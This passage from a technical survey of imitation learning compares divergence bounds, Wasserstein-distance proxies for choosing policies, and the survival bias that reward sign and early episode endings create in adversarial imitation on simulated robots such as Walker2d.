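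The paper also shows that the dependence on εT cannot be improved. In its example, one wrong action at the start sends the learner over a cliff, where it receives a penalty at every remaining step. If the learner makes that mistake with probability ε, its return falls by about εT on average.

Matching moments is a much weaker requirement than a small KL. On Walker2d, a learner that never falls and matches the expert's average speed to within 0.1 metres per second loses at most about 106 points, or 2% of the return. The mirror-image runner matches the expert's speed, uprightness and control cost exactly despite its infinite KL. Moments are also easier to estimate, because a sample average is enough. One standard way of estimating KL needs the average of an exponential, which a few rare, large values can dominate. Swamy and colleagues note that this average is difficult to estimate with few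 samples.

The guarantee no longer holds if the true reward lies outside the class. Suppose the designer includes speed and uprightness, but the true reward also subtracts up to 2 per step for hard landings. A learner could match both moments perfectly and still lose 2,000 points, and more demonstrations of the same kind would not reveal the problem. In general, the omitted part of the reward can increase the loss by as much as T times its range.

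A neural-network discriminator also defines a class, but nobody knows whether the true reward belongs to it. Xu and colleagues warn against inferring a small return gap from a small distance when the discriminators are simple. If they are all constant functions, the distance is zero for every learner. Their finite-sample theorem shows what a richer class costs:

return gap ≤ ‖r‖ / (1 − γ) × (approximation error + estimation error + optimisation error)

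The theorem assumes that some weighted sum of discriminators, plus a constant, equals the true reward. The factor ‖r‖ is the smallest total weight for which this holds, and it falls as the discriminator class grows. The estimation error rises with the class's ability to fit random labels and falls with the number of samples. The approximation error is the error left when no available policy matches the demonstrations, and the optimisation error comes from imperfect training.

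For discriminators with values between −1 and 1, one part of the estimation error is 12√(log(2/δ) / m), where m is the number of independent state-action pairs and δ is the chance that the bound fails. For the Walker2d-like robot and a δ of 5%, this part alone requires about 17,000 pairs to keep the guaranteed loss below 10%. Four demonstrations contain at most 4,000 pairs, and consecutive pairs are far from independent. Yet Ghasemipour and colleagues reached returns of around 4,000 on the Walker task with four demonstrations, so imitation can work far better than this theory guarantees.

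Xu and colleagues found some evidence for the trade-off in experiments on three simulated robots. They added a penalty on steep changes in the discriminator's output between nearby inputs. A moderate penalty gave better returns than a very strong one or none, although they ran only three seeds.

Reaching a small divergence can also take many interactions. In a tree where each of 20 steps offers three actions, there are about 3.5 billion possible episodes, and the learner may have to search them for the one that matches the expert. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2023) proves that standard IRL can need a number of interactions that grows exponentially with the horizon. The paper's faster methods avoid this exponential growth by starting the learner from states in the demonstrations, but in the worst case their loss in return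 grows with the square of the horizon.

### Faster rates from a 2026 theory

*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) studies how quickly additional demonstrations help in a form of IRL that, like MaxEntIRL, gives the policy a bonus for randomness. It measures the KL between the distributions of whole runs. This is never smaller than the KL between occupancy measures, so a small value gives at least as strong a guarantee as the same value between occupancy measures.

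The excess KL is the KL beyond that of the best policy the reward class can produce, and it comes from limited data. It provably falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrated runs. Earlier results gave a rate of 1/√n for an equivalent quantity. The square root in Pinsker's inequality slows both rates, so halving the guaranteed loss takes four times as many demonstrations at the 1/n rate and sixteen times as many at the 1/√n rate.

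According to large-sample theory, if the environment is deterministic and the expert fits the model exactly, the average KL is about d / 2n for a reward with d features learned from n demonstrations. With ten features, getting below 0.0155 nats would take about 320 demonstrations. If the true reward is also a weighted sum of those features, matching them bounds the return gap directly, without requiring a small KL.

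The theorem needs several conditions:

- The horizon is fixed, and the demonstrations are independent runs.
- The learned reward is a weighted sum of known, bounded features.
- Different weights lead to different behaviour, so the data can identify them.
- There are enough demonstrations, and the number required grows as the bonus for randomness shrinks.

The result still holds when no reward in the class explains the expert, but then the KL of the best available policy remains, no matter how much data is collected. If that KL is 2 nats, Pinsker's inequality never gives a useful guarantee for the Walker2d-like robot. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also prove that, in the deterministic case where the expert fits the model, no method can estimate the reward weights at a faster rate, up to logarithmic factors.

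The results are purely theoretical, and the paper calls for experiments to see how the rates carry over to practical problems. The theorem does not cover f-IRL on Walker2d because the reward there is a neural network rather than a weighted sum of fixed features. The theorem also describes the exact solution of the training problem, whereas f-IRL only partially updates its policy in each round.

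## Whether distance to the demonstrations ranks policies by return

A designer can't tell from a bound on lost return which of two policies is better, but has to compare policies to set learning rates and network sizes, decide when to stop training, and choose which policy to keep. According to *A Survey of Imitation Learning Methods, Environments and Metrics* (2024), imitation researchers most often score policies with the environment's own reward. Where that reward is missing, the obvious substitute is the distance between the policy's behaviour and the demonstrations. This works to the extent that ranking policies by distance gives the same order as ranking them by return.

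### The Wasserstein distance

Most tests of this idea use the Wasserstein distance, which stays informative when two distributions have nothing in common. Picture the learner's states as piles of earth and the expert's states as holes of the same total size. The Wasserstein distance is the average distance the earth travels under the cheapest plan for filling the holes:

W(p, q) = minimum over P of Σ Pᵢⱼ × d(xᵢ, yⱼ)

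Here xᵢ is one of the learner's states, yⱼ is one of the expert's, and d is the distance between them. Pᵢⱼ is the share of all the earth that goes from pile i to hole j. The plan P must empty every pile and exactly fill every hole.

Suppose an expert runs at 4.2, 4.3 and 4.4 metres per second at three moments, and speed is all that matters. One learner runs at 3.9, 4.0 and 4.1, and another stands still. Neither learner ever matches any of the expert's speeds, so for both the KL divergence is infinite and the Jensen-Shannon divergence is at its maximum. The Wasserstein distance is 0.3 for the first learner and 4.3 for the second. It can therefore measure a poor learner's progress even before the learner reaches any of the expert's states.

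The distance also comes with its own bound on return. If the reward changes by at most L for each unit of distance, then moving the learner's states onto the expert's changes the average reward by at most L × W. With episodes of T steps and a reward that depends only on the matched quantities:

return gap ≤ T × L × W

Like the KL bound, this limits the loss but does not rank policies. A third learner that runs at 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7 is also 0.3 away from the expert, but it gets a higher return than the expert.

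The ranking also depends on the choice of d. A common choice divides each coordinate by its standard deviation in the demonstrations and then takes the Euclidean distance. On Walker2d, speed is one of 17 coordinates. Suppose the expert's speed has a standard deviation of 0.5 metres per second. A learner that runs two standard deviations too slowly but matches everything else is at distance 2, and it loses about 1,000 points over a full episode. A learner that matches the speed but is off by half a standard deviation on each of the other 16 coordinates is also at distance 2, because √(16 × 0.25) = 2, but it loses almost nothing if it stays upright.

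### A distance proposed as a score

Dadashi, Hussenot and colleagues (2020), in *Primal Wasserstein Imitation Learning*, trained imitators on this distance and also proposed it as a measure of success for tasks whose reward nobody can write down. Their method, PWIL, gives the learner more reward when its current state-action pair has a shorter distance to travel to the demonstrations, and it uses no discriminator.

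The plan with the smallest total distance depends on the whole episode, but reinforcement learning works best with a reward at every step. PWIL therefore uses a greedy plan that sends each new pair to the nearest expert pairs that are not yet fully matched. Suppose the expert's states are at 0 and 3 on a line, and the learner visits 2 and then 5. The greedy plan sends 2 to 3 and then has to send 5 to 0, for a total of 6. The best plan sends 2 to 0 and 5 to 3, for a total of 4. In Dadashi and colleagues' three-state example, the totals are 7 and 5. The greedy total is never below the smallest total, so reducing it lowers an upper bound on the Wasserstein distance.

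When Dadashi and colleagues removed the limit on how much of the learner's behaviour could be matched to each expert pair, the learner only had to stay near some part of the demonstrations, and return dropped substantially on Ant, Walker2d and HalfCheetah. Return also dropped on every robot except Hopper when they computed d without dividing by the standard deviations.

"Primal Wasserstein Imitation Learning" compares its method, PWIL, with discriminator-actor-critic (DAC), an adversarial method descended from GAIL, on six simulated tasks with ten seeds each. On Hopper, Ant and Humanoid (a two-legged body with many more joints than Walker2d), PWIL ended closer to the expert than DAC and had the higher return. On Reacher it ended farther away and had the lower return. On HalfCheetah the distances were similar but PWIL's return was higher, and on Walker2d PWIL was closer but the returns were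 similar.

The distance never ranked the two methods in the wrong order, but in two of the six cases it either failed to reflect a difference in return or showed one that didn't exist. Walker2d may just be a case of saturation, where both learners ran well and the remaining distance came from details of the gait.

PWIL also learned to open a door with a simulated hand from video of 25 human demonstrations. Raw pixel differences would have been a poor d, so Dadashi and colleagues first trained a network to align the frames of different demonstrations and measured distances between the network's outputs. The learner consistently opened the door. In a setting like this, though, the score is reliable only if the learned representation is good.

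### Noisy experts and trained imitators

*Imitation Learning from Observation through Optimal Transport* (Chang, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2023) tests this more directly. Its method, OOPS, learns from the expert's states alone. It matches transitions (pairs of consecutive states) and computes a close approximation to the lowest-cost transport plan at the end of each episode. Each transition's reward is minus its share of the transport cost, so the rewards in an episode add up to minus the distance.

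To check this proxy reward against the true one, they added random noise to the expert policy, with standard deviations from 0 to 1.5. They then plotted total proxy reward against total true reward, averaging five trajectories per point. The two were strongly correlated in every environment.

They also compared fully trained imitators, this time by their distance from the expert in states and actions together. The table gives each imitator's return after training on ten demonstrations, as a fraction of the expert's return. The version of PWIL here uses only states, and OOPS uses the reinforcement learning algorithm TD3.

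| Task | Return, PWIL | Return, OOPS | Closer to the expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.98 | 0.97 | OOPS |
| Walker2d | 0.87 | 0.95 | PWIL |
| HalfCheetah | 0.01 | 1.05 | OOPS |
| Ant | 0.78 | 1.00 | OOPS |
| Humanoid | 0.23 | 0.64 | OOPS |

Chang and colleagues identify Walker2d as the one task where distance and return disagree, since PWIL was closer to the expert there but had the lower return. Hopper is nearly a second, although a difference of 0.01 is within the noise. The distance identified the worse imitator when one had plainly failed, but it was little help in ranking them when both had nearly succeeded.

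Noisy experts are an easier test because they are all the same policy with different amounts of noise, and more noise both moves the robot away from the expert's states and makes it fall. Distance and return will therefore correlate across these policies even if they have little else in common. The noisy experts also range from expert running to collapse, whereas the two imitators on Walker2d differ by about 350 points out of 4,370.

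The most important reason is that training keeps changes in behaviour that reduce the distance, whether or not they help with the task, whereas noise is added without regard to the distance. Once a policy has made the easy improvements, the remaining difference in distance between it and another trained policy may have nothing to do with return. A calibration plot made from noisy experts contains no such policies, so it can't show whether distance still tracks return once a learner optimises it.

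Chang and colleagues then changed their method to match single states instead of transitions. Return fell by 33.9% on Walker2d but changed by less than 1% on each of the other four robots. They explain that a learner can visit the right states in the wrong order and still have a distance of zero. This does harm in some environments, they say, depending on how the state represents the robot and how the robot moves. The reward may also depend on actions, which a pair of consecutive states partly reveals.

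This explanation is incomplete for Walker2d. The state includes forward speed, so a learner that matched the expert's states exactly would have the same average speed, regardless of the order in which it visited them. With full-length episodes, it could lose return only through the tiny control cost. The missing third of the return must therefore be due to learners that did not match the states very well, or that fell. Chang and colleagues also suggest that local order gives a more faithful training signal, which fits better. But their figure is an average over only five seeds with no spread reported, so a couple of failed runs could explain the missing return.

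This probably doesn't explain the forward KL anomaly, even though both cases involve matching single states on Walker2d. The reverse KL and Jensen-Shannon versions of f-IRL also match single states, and EQB raised their return on the same robot.

The same paper uses f-IRL with forward KL as a baseline. On Walker2d it reached 0.42 of the expert's return with one demonstration, 0.38 with four and 0.39 with ten, compared with the roughly 90% that Ni and colleagues had reported. A short training budget is a simpler explanation for these low scores than a weakness in forward KL. Chang and colleagues gave every method a million steps in the simulator. In Wu and Choudhury's runs, MaxEntIRL needed 1.48 million policy-training steps to reach 70% of the expert's return on Walker2d, and plain f-IRL performed about as well as MaxEntIRL. More demonstrations would not help a learner that had too few training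 steps. Chang and colleagues do not report the forward KL of these policies, so we cannot tell whether the objective was improving.

Small changes to how the distance was computed affected the results. Replacing the close approximation with PWIL's greedy plan reduced return by 7.8% on Walker2d and 45.5% on HalfCheetah. OOPS normally takes the square root of the straight-line distance, which gives less weight to large differences. Using the distance without the square root reduced return by 1.4% on Walker2d and 22.8% on Humanoid. Two teams could therefore both report "the Wasserstein distance to the expert" and rank the same policies differently.

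### Choosing settings without the reward

In *Hyperparameter Selection for Imitation Learning* (2021), Hussenot, Andrychowicz and colleagues ran the largest test of whether such measures are good enough for practical decisions. They point out that researchers usually tune imitation algorithms on the true reward, which defeats the purpose because anyone with that reward could train on it directly.

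They used nine tasks. Five involved controlling the simulated bodies Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah, Ant and Humanoid. The other four came from Adroit, a suite in which a simulated hand turns a pen, opens a door, hammers a nail or moves an object to a target. The algorithms were behavioural cloning, an adversarial method and PWIL. For each algorithm on each task, they trained agents with 100 random combinations of settings and five seeds per combination, for a total of more than 10,000 agents.

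They then imitated a practitioner's position. They drew 25 of the 100 combinations, picked the best one according to some proxy, and looked up the true return of the winner. They did this 100 times for each proxy. The candidates were:

- **Action error**, the squared difference between the agent's and the expert's actions in the expert's states.
- **State divergence**, the Wasserstein distance between the states the agent visits and those in the demonstrations.
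- **Random network distillation**, which trains one network to copy another's random outputs on the demonstrations. The copy is poor on unfamiliar states, so its error measures how far the agent has strayed.
- **Imitation return**, the total of the learned reward over an episode.

State divergence was the best proxy for return with all three algorithms. When Hussenot and colleagues used it to choose the algorithm as well as the settings, the chosen policies had about the same return as the demonstrator on both groups of tasks. It also helped in deciding when to stop training, and it worked about as well when measured on the training demonstrations as on held-out ones.

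The imitation return did poorly, usually worse than the action error. This is surprising because in IRL the learned reward is the method's own estimate of the goal. In the adversarial method, that reward changes with the policy, so a total of 900 in one run can't be compared with 700 in another. Some settings also rescale the reward directly. PWIL's reward stays on one scale for given settings, but Hussenot and colleagues suspect that its greedy plan gives too loose a bound on the Adroit tasks.

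The action error had a different fault. It favoured behavioural cloning even where another algorithm was clearly better, probably because behavioural cloning minimises that same error. A measure is less useful for comparing algorithms when one of them has been trained to minimise it. State divergence had less of this problem because none of the three algorithms minimised it directly, although PWIL came close by minimising a state-action version.

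On the Adroit tasks, by contrast, each of the three algorithms did much worse when its settings were chosen by a proxy than when they were chosen by the true return. Papers that tune on return can therefore badly overestimate how well an algorithm would do on a real task. Choosing by return can even produce imitators that beat the expert, as behavioural cloning did on the pen task. Hussenot and colleagues call this an artefact of the selection, because the algorithm itself is designed only to copy the expert.

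The alternative to a proxy is to tune on a similar task that has a reward. This worked less well than tuning by state divergence, even with every other task in the group available for tuning. The adversarial method's best settings for Hopper gave 0.54 of the expert's return on Walker2d and 0.12 on Ant, whereas settings chosen on those robots gave 1.01 and 1.03.

An appendix to *Hyperparameter Selection for Imitation Learning* measures how well the proxies rank policies by return, using Spearman's rank correlation. *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) defines this as the ordinary correlation between two lists of ranks, so a value of 1 means that the proxy and the return put the policies in the same order. The appendix also reports how often a randomly chosen good policy, with more than 75% of the expert's return, has a lower value of the metric than a randomly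 chosen poor one. State divergence scored best on both measures, but the appendix says only that the proxies in general "somewhat preserve the ranking".

A proxy with a high rank correlation can also fail to pick the best policy. Suppose five policies have returns of 1,000, 2,000, 3,000, 4,000 and 5,000, and a proxy orders them correctly except for swapping the top two. The rank correlation is 0.9, but a designer who picks the proxy's top policy gets 1,000 less return than the best policy would give. *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* therefore also measures regret, the gap between the best policy available and the best of the k policies that the proxy ranks highest. Here the regret is 1,000 for k = 1 and zero for k = 2, because a designer who could test the top two policies in the real task would find the best one. Hussenot and colleagues also rebalanced their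 policies so that the returns were evenly spread, so their rank correlations include many easy comparisons between good policies and very poor ones.

Not every measure of divergence does this well. In a comparison in *Imitation Learning by State-Only Distribution Matching* (2022), the experimenters chose f-IRL policies by their lowest estimated Jensen-Shannon divergence over ten rounds of training, and the returns of the chosen policies varied widely. The cause could be the divergence, the estimate or f-IRL's instability, but the variation is a reason not to assume that the result for the Wasserstein distance holds for distances in general.

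The favourable evidence also comes mostly from one group of researchers. Dadashi and Hussenot worked on both PWIL and the selection study, and both are chapters of Hussenot's thesis, *Apprenticeship Learning* (2022). Chang and colleagues, who worked separately, got more mixed results on trained imitators.

### When the demonstrator is a person

For the five simulated bodies in these studies, the expert was a program trained on the true reward. It behaves consistently, the learner has the same body and can take the same actions, and matching the expert more closely usually raises the learner's return. None of this is guaranteed when the demonstrators are human.

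Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, trained more than 500,000 adversarial imitators and compared demonstrations from a program with human demonstrations on Adroit's door and hammer tasks. AIRL's reward, which corresponds to reverse KL, gave the best results with the program's demonstrations, while GAIL's reward, which corresponds to Jensen-Shannon, did better with the human ones. Showing the discriminator the expert's actions as well as the states improved results with the program's demonstrations but worsened them with the human ones.

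Part of the reason is that no learner could match these people exactly. They sometimes paused to think, so in the same state they usually did nothing and occasionally made the decisive move. They also ended each demonstration when they considered the task done, while the learner's episodes always lasted 200 steps. If a person finishes in 180 steps, the learner has 20 more to fill, or 10% of its time. If it spends them in states the person never entered, reverse KL is infinite however good the rest of the episode is. The Jensen-Shannon divergence, in the halved form that Orsini and colleagues use, is only about 0.036, and its maximum is 0.69. Orsini and colleagues suspect that this upper limit on the penalty makes GAIL's reward more forgiving of human data.

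The human demonstrations also don't always maximise the true reward. The door task gives the most reward when the door is fully open, and people sometimes stopped a little before that. In the hammer task, some demonstrations had a low return and were probably failures. A learner could therefore lower its return by matching these demonstrations more closely, even though that is what it is trained to do. Orsini and colleagues avoid generalising from two tasks, but they conclude that demonstrations from programs are a poor substitute for human ones. If so, the rankings on Walker2d and similar tasks probably make the distance look like a better guide to return than it would be with human demonstrations.

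### Similarity to people and usefulness for training robots

Some models that imitate people, such as simulated drivers and coworkers, are built for a robot to practise with, not to do the task themselves. Engineers usually judge these models by how closely they resemble recorded people. Jiang, Kulic and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility*, tested whether the models that score best on resemblance also produce the best robots.

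They built eight models of highway drivers and six models of a person handing over an object, most of them fitted to recordings. They trained a robot policy with each model, using three seeds, and tested every policy against versions of all the models fitted to separate recordings. They then measured the regret from choosing the training model by a similarity score. Regret ranges from 0, when the score picks the model that trained the best robot, to 1, when it picks the model that trained the worst.

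| Similarity score | Regret, highway | Regret, handover |
|---|---|---|
| Fréchet distance, learned features | 0.00 to 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Fréchet distance, principal components | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Density, learned features | mostly 0.44 to 0.61 | 0.00 to 0.02 |
| Density, principal components | mostly 0.01 | 0.07 |
| Average KL over hand-picked features | 0.00 | 1.00 |

The Fréchet distance is related to the Wasserstein distance and compares normal distributions fitted to the two samples. Density measures how tightly the generated behaviour clusters around real examples. Learned features and principal components are two ways of compressing a trajectory into a few numbers. The ranges come from varying the details of the compression.

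The model with the lowest average KL was the best training partner on the highway but the worst in the handover task. In the handover task, that model reproduced the shape of recorded hand movements and looked among the most lifelike. On the highway, the model with the lowest average KL had a crash rate of 63%, while three simple rule-based models almost never crashed but scored worse. The KL covered speed, acceleration, distance to the car ahead and that car's relative speed, and a model can roughly match the distributions of all four and still crash.

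Jiang and colleagues also found that training a policy with the driver model used in the test is not always best. A policy trained and tested with one rule-based driver model scored 26.9, but policies trained with five of the other models scored higher on the same test. The robot may have learned to cope with more situations by training in reckless traffic. However, the two models that drove almost at random produced poor policies, so difficulty alone was not the cause.

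With so few models and only one pick per score, a small change in a score can swing the regret from 0 to 1, so the individual entries are less reliable than the overall finding of inconsistency. The baseline is also odd, because Jiang and colleagues call the average regret of all their scores the regret of a random choice, but picking a model at random could do better or worse than that average. The study is also a harder test of similarity than the imitation benchmarks are. On Walker2d, the designer wants a policy that copies the expert's running, whereas here the copy is useful only to the extent that it helps a second learner.

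## Episodes that end early and rewards that favour survival

In Walker2d, a fall ends the episode, so the robot loses any reward it could have earned in the remaining steps. A state distribution does not reflect this loss, because its probabilities sum to 1 whether the episode lasted 1,000 steps or 200.

When episodes vary in length, the identity between return and average reward becomes:

expected return = expected episode length × Σ q × r

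Here q pools the visited steps of many episodes. A learner whose q is close to the expert's p can still have much shorter episodes, because the falls that end them take only a few steps. The discriminator doesn't account for this difference in length. It trains on equal-sized batches from the expert and the learner, and 1,000 pairs from five short runs look much like 1,000 pairs from one long run, apart from the few recorded during falls.

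### A constructed example

The numbers in this example are invented to illustrate the problem. An expert runs at 4.3 metres per second and earns 5.3 per step, counting the upright bonus and ignoring the control cost. It stays up for all 1,000 steps, so its return is 5,300. Two learners imitate it:

- Learner A copies the expert perfectly for 190 steps and falls over the next 10.
- Learner B stays up for the whole episode but goes 10% slower, at 3.87 metres per second. It matches the expert in everything else.

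Learner A spends 95% of its 200 steps as the expert does and 5% in states the expert never enters, so its forward KL is −log 0.95, or 0.05 nats. For learner B, suppose that its speed and the expert's each follow a Gaussian distribution with a standard deviation of 0.3. The KL between two Gaussians with equal variance is the squared difference of their means divided by twice the variance, which here is 0.43² / (2 × 0.3²), or 1.03 nats.

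| | Steps | Forward KL | Forward KL, padded | Return | Share of expert's return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learner A | 200 | 0.05 | 1.66 | about 1,000 | about 20% |
| Learner B | 1,000 | 1.03 | 1.03 | 4,870 | 92% |

Forward KL is about twenty times smaller for learner A than for learner B, even though learner A earns only a fifth as much as the expert. Jensen-Shannon divergence also ranks the worse learner as closer to the expert, at about 0.04 for learner A and 0.4 for learner B. Reverse KL is infinite for learner A if the expert never enters the falling states. But if the expert spent even one step in 100,000 there, learner A's reverse KL would be only 0.38, again below learner B's 1.03. The fixed-horizon bound would limit learner A's loss of return to about 300 points, but the actual loss is about 4,300 because learner A's episodes don't have the length that the bound assumes.

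In the padded column, a robot that falls stays in an artificial "ended" state until step 1,000 and receives no reward there. Learner A now spends 19% of its time behaving like the expert, 1% falling and 80% in the ended state. Its forward KL rises to −log 0.19, or 1.66 nats, which corrects the order of the two learners.

Episode length might also explain the Walker2d anomaly that Wu and Choudhury reported, but nobody has shown that it does, and Hopper and Ant can end their episodes early too.

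### Rewards that are always positive or always negative

Episode length also affects training directly, through the sign of the learned reward. When an episode ends, a standard reinforcement learning program in effect assigns zero reward to every later step. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, pointed out that this biases the learner. GAIL's reward, −log(1 − D), is positive for every value of D, so staying alive always adds to the total. Another common choice, log D, is always negative, so ending the episode prevents the total from falling further. Both effects occur whatever the demonstrations contain.

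The bias can easily outweigh the reward for imitating the expert. Under −log(1 − D), a robot that scores D = 0.1 on every step of a full 1,000-step episode collects 105, while one that behaves exactly like the expert, with D = 0.5, but falls after 100 steps collects 69. Under log D, a perfect imitator collects −693 over 1,000 steps, while a robot that scores D = 0.01 and collapses after 20 steps collects −92.

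A positive reward suits a running robot, which should stay up anyway, but it does harm when the expert finishes a task quickly. In an example from Kostrikov and colleagues, the expert goes from the start to a halfway point and then to the goal. A learner reaches the halfway point, goes back to the start, and then repeats the expert's two moves. The move from start to halfway makes up half of the expert's moves and half of the learner's, so its D is 0.5. The final move makes up half of the expert's moves but a quarter of the learner's, so its D is 2/3. The step back has a D of 0. With a reward of −log(1 − D) and a discount factor of 0.99, the direct route earns 1.78 and the detour earns 2.44.

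Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, show that this doesn't depend on the particular numbers chosen. They assume an ideal discriminator that gives a fixed positive reward for each expert action and zero for any other. Looping forever just short of the goal then yields more discounted reward than finishing whenever the discount factor is above 0.618, and discount factors used in practice are nearly always close to 1.

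Kostrikov and colleagues fixed the discriminator's output at 0.5 for every state-action pair, so the demonstrations had no effect on training. With the reward −log(1 − D), the learner still reached a return of about 1,000 on Hopper, roughly a third of the expert's, and outperformed behavioural cloning. Hopper and Walker2d both add a bonus of 1 to the return for each step upright, so the learner on Hopper may have done little more than stay upright.

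Another experiment used a simulated robot arm that had to reach one of three blocks as fast as possible, or push one block next to another. People gave the demonstrations through a virtual reality headset. A learner with the positive reward and no correction failed completely when given 600 demonstrations.

Wang (2021), in *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning*, compared eight reward formulas in GAIL, with five demonstrations and five seeds. The table gives normalised returns for five of the formulas, on a scale where 1 is about the expert's level:

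| Reward | Range | Walker2d | Hopper | Ant | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | above 0 | 1.07 | 1.01 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| D | 0 to 1 | 1.08 | 1.01 | 1.11 | 1.10 |
| exp(D) | 1 to 2.72 | 0.24 | 0.56 | −0.01 | 1.11 |
| log D | below 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 1.10 |
| log D − log(1 − D) | any value | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 1.11 |

Every reward formula worked on HalfCheetah, whose episodes always run to full length. On the other three robots, the learner learned nothing from log D or from AIRL's reward, log D − log(1 − D). AIRL's reward can take either sign, but as Kostrikov and colleagues explain, it is mostly negative early in training, when the discriminator can easily tell the learner from the expert. The learner then loses less reward by falling, because a fall ends the episode.

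The row for exp(D) shows that a positive reward isn't enough. This formula gives a reward between 1 and 2.72 at every step, so imitating the expert well adds fairly little to the reward the agent already gets for surviving.

Wang suggests that survival bias may be less widespread than people think, but nearly all of the tasks either reward staying upright or have episodes of fixed length, so a survival bonus could do little harm. The reinforcement learning algorithm also mattered. On a two-legged walker from another simulator, AIRL's reward did very well with TD3 but poorly with PPO, the algorithm used for the table.

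Implementations of the same method can differ in the sign of their reward. *DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) includes two tiny tasks in which the learner can either alternate between two states for ten steps or end the episode early. Every step earns 1 in the first task and −1 in the second. Two public implementations of GAIL matched the expert in the first task and did worse than random in the second. A third implementation had the opposite results. A benchmark of only walking robots would have ranked the first two far above the third, although the difference has nothing to do with how well they infer a goal.

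### Learning a reward for the end of an episode

Kostrikov and colleagues' correction is to learn the reward for having ended instead of leaving it at zero. When an episode reaches a terminal state, their program adds a transition into an absorbing state, which leads only to itself. An extra input to the discriminator is 1 in this state, and all the other inputs are 0. The program treats the demonstrations the same way, so the discriminator can learn whether the expert's episodes also end. The final step of an episode then has the value:

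r(s_T, a_T) + γ × r_end / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99, the absorbing state's reward is multiplied by 99 in the return. If the expert always finishes the task, the discriminator gives the absorbing state a high reward, and the learner no longer gains by delaying the end of the episode. If the expert never falls, only the learner's data contain the absorbing state, so the discriminator gives it a low reward and falling greatly reduces the learner's return. Kostrikov and colleagues tried using this formula directly in the program, but training was much less stable than when the critic learned the value step by step.

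With the correction, the learner quickly learned both arm tasks. The full method, DAC, also reuses old experience and needs about a tenth as many interactions as earlier adversarial methods, so its overall scores don't isolate the effect of the absorbing state.

The correction changes what the learner gains by ending an episode, but it barely changes the measured divergence. The paper's pseudocode stores only one absorbing-state step per episode, not the 800 needed to fill learner A's episode to 1,000 steps. Learner A's forward KL would rise only from 0.051 to 0.056 if computed from these stored steps. A designer comparing policies by divergence still has to pad the episodes in full.

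The large study by Orsini and colleagues supports the diagnosis. In five of its ten tasks, episodes vary in length and tend to last longer when the learner does well. Without an absorbing state, −log(1 − D) did much better on these tasks than the other reward formulas, but the advantage disappeared once Orsini and colleagues added one. They infer that reward bias, rather than imitation of the expert, drove much of the learning. High returns on Walker2d or Hopper are therefore weak evidence that a method without an absorbing state has learned the goal from the demonstrations.

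### When an episode can end in success or failure

The absorbing state is the same however the episode ended. Jena and colleagues tested whether this matters in five small grid worlds, in which a learner has to reach a goal or open a door. In the first two, the episode ends only when the learner succeeds. In the other three, it also ends if the learner opens the wrong door, opens the blue door before the red one, or touches lava. The table gives the success rates:

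| Reward | Empty room | Locked door | Red door among four | Red door, then blue | Lava |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| log D | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| log D, with D fixed at 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.00 | 0.65 |
| DAC | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| log D − log(1 − D) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.97 |

With four doors, DAC succeeded about as often as a learner that opened one at random. Jena and colleagues attribute this to the reward for the absorbing state entered when an episode ends, which can dominate the total because it is counted many times. The discriminator can give a low reward to the step that opens the wrong door, but that step is counted only once. A separate absorbing state for each kind of ending might fix this, as long as the program can tell the endings apart.

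The comparison is somewhat unfair to DAC because Jena and colleagues wrote their own version, which doesn't reuse old experience and learned slowly. They also ran only three seeds.

They call log D − log(1 − D) a neutral reward and argue that it removes both biases. Their proof assumes an ideal discriminator that gives a fixed positive reward for expert actions and an equal penalty for all others. Early in training, a real discriminator gives penalties far more often than positive rewards, which pushes the learner to end the episode. This push helps in the grid worlds, where the expert finishes in about ten steps. On Wang's falling robots, the same formula scored zero. The row with D fixed at 0.5 shows what the push can achieve without any demonstrations, including a perfect score in the empty room.

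A designer who controls the simulator can avoid the issue by making every episode the same length, so that a fallen robot lies on the ground until time runs out. This isn't always possible, and some tasks, such as most games, have a natural end.

### Formulas found by automated search

Recent work on the reward formula has focused more on stability than on sign. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025), a survey, notes that −log(1 − D) grows sharply as D approaches 1, so small changes in the discriminator can destabilise training. It describes a remedy, CREDO, that caps the reward at a chosen maximum. Orsini and colleagues had found only small gains from capping this formula. *Unlocking the Potential of Soft Actor-Critic for Imitation Learning* (2025) trains walking robots with an imitation reward that always lies between 0 and 1, plus a separate reward for following a commanded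 speed. The imitation reward is stable but never negative, so it still favours survival.

Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025), in *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, used a search to choose the reward formula. They started with four known formulas: GAIL's, AIRL's, log D and one derived from forward KL. In each of ten generations, the program picked 20 pairs of formulas and gave each pair, with its scores, to the language model GPT-4.1-mini, which wrote a new formula as code. The program then trained imitators with each new formula on a simplified version of Space Invaders. It scored each formula by the Wasserstein distance between its imitators' play and the expert's, and kept the ten best. The search tried 200 formulas in three hours and never used the game's own score.

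The winner was:

r = 0.5 × sigmoid(x) × (tanh(x) + 1), where x = log(p / q)

In terms of the discriminator's output, this equals D³ / (D² + (1 − D)²). It lies between 0 and 1 and falls off much faster than GAIL's reward where the learner behaves unlike the expert:

| x = log(p / q) | −2 | −1 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL's reward | 0.13 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 2.13 | 5.01 |
| Discovered reward | 0.002 | 0.03 | 0.25 | 0.86 | 0.99 |

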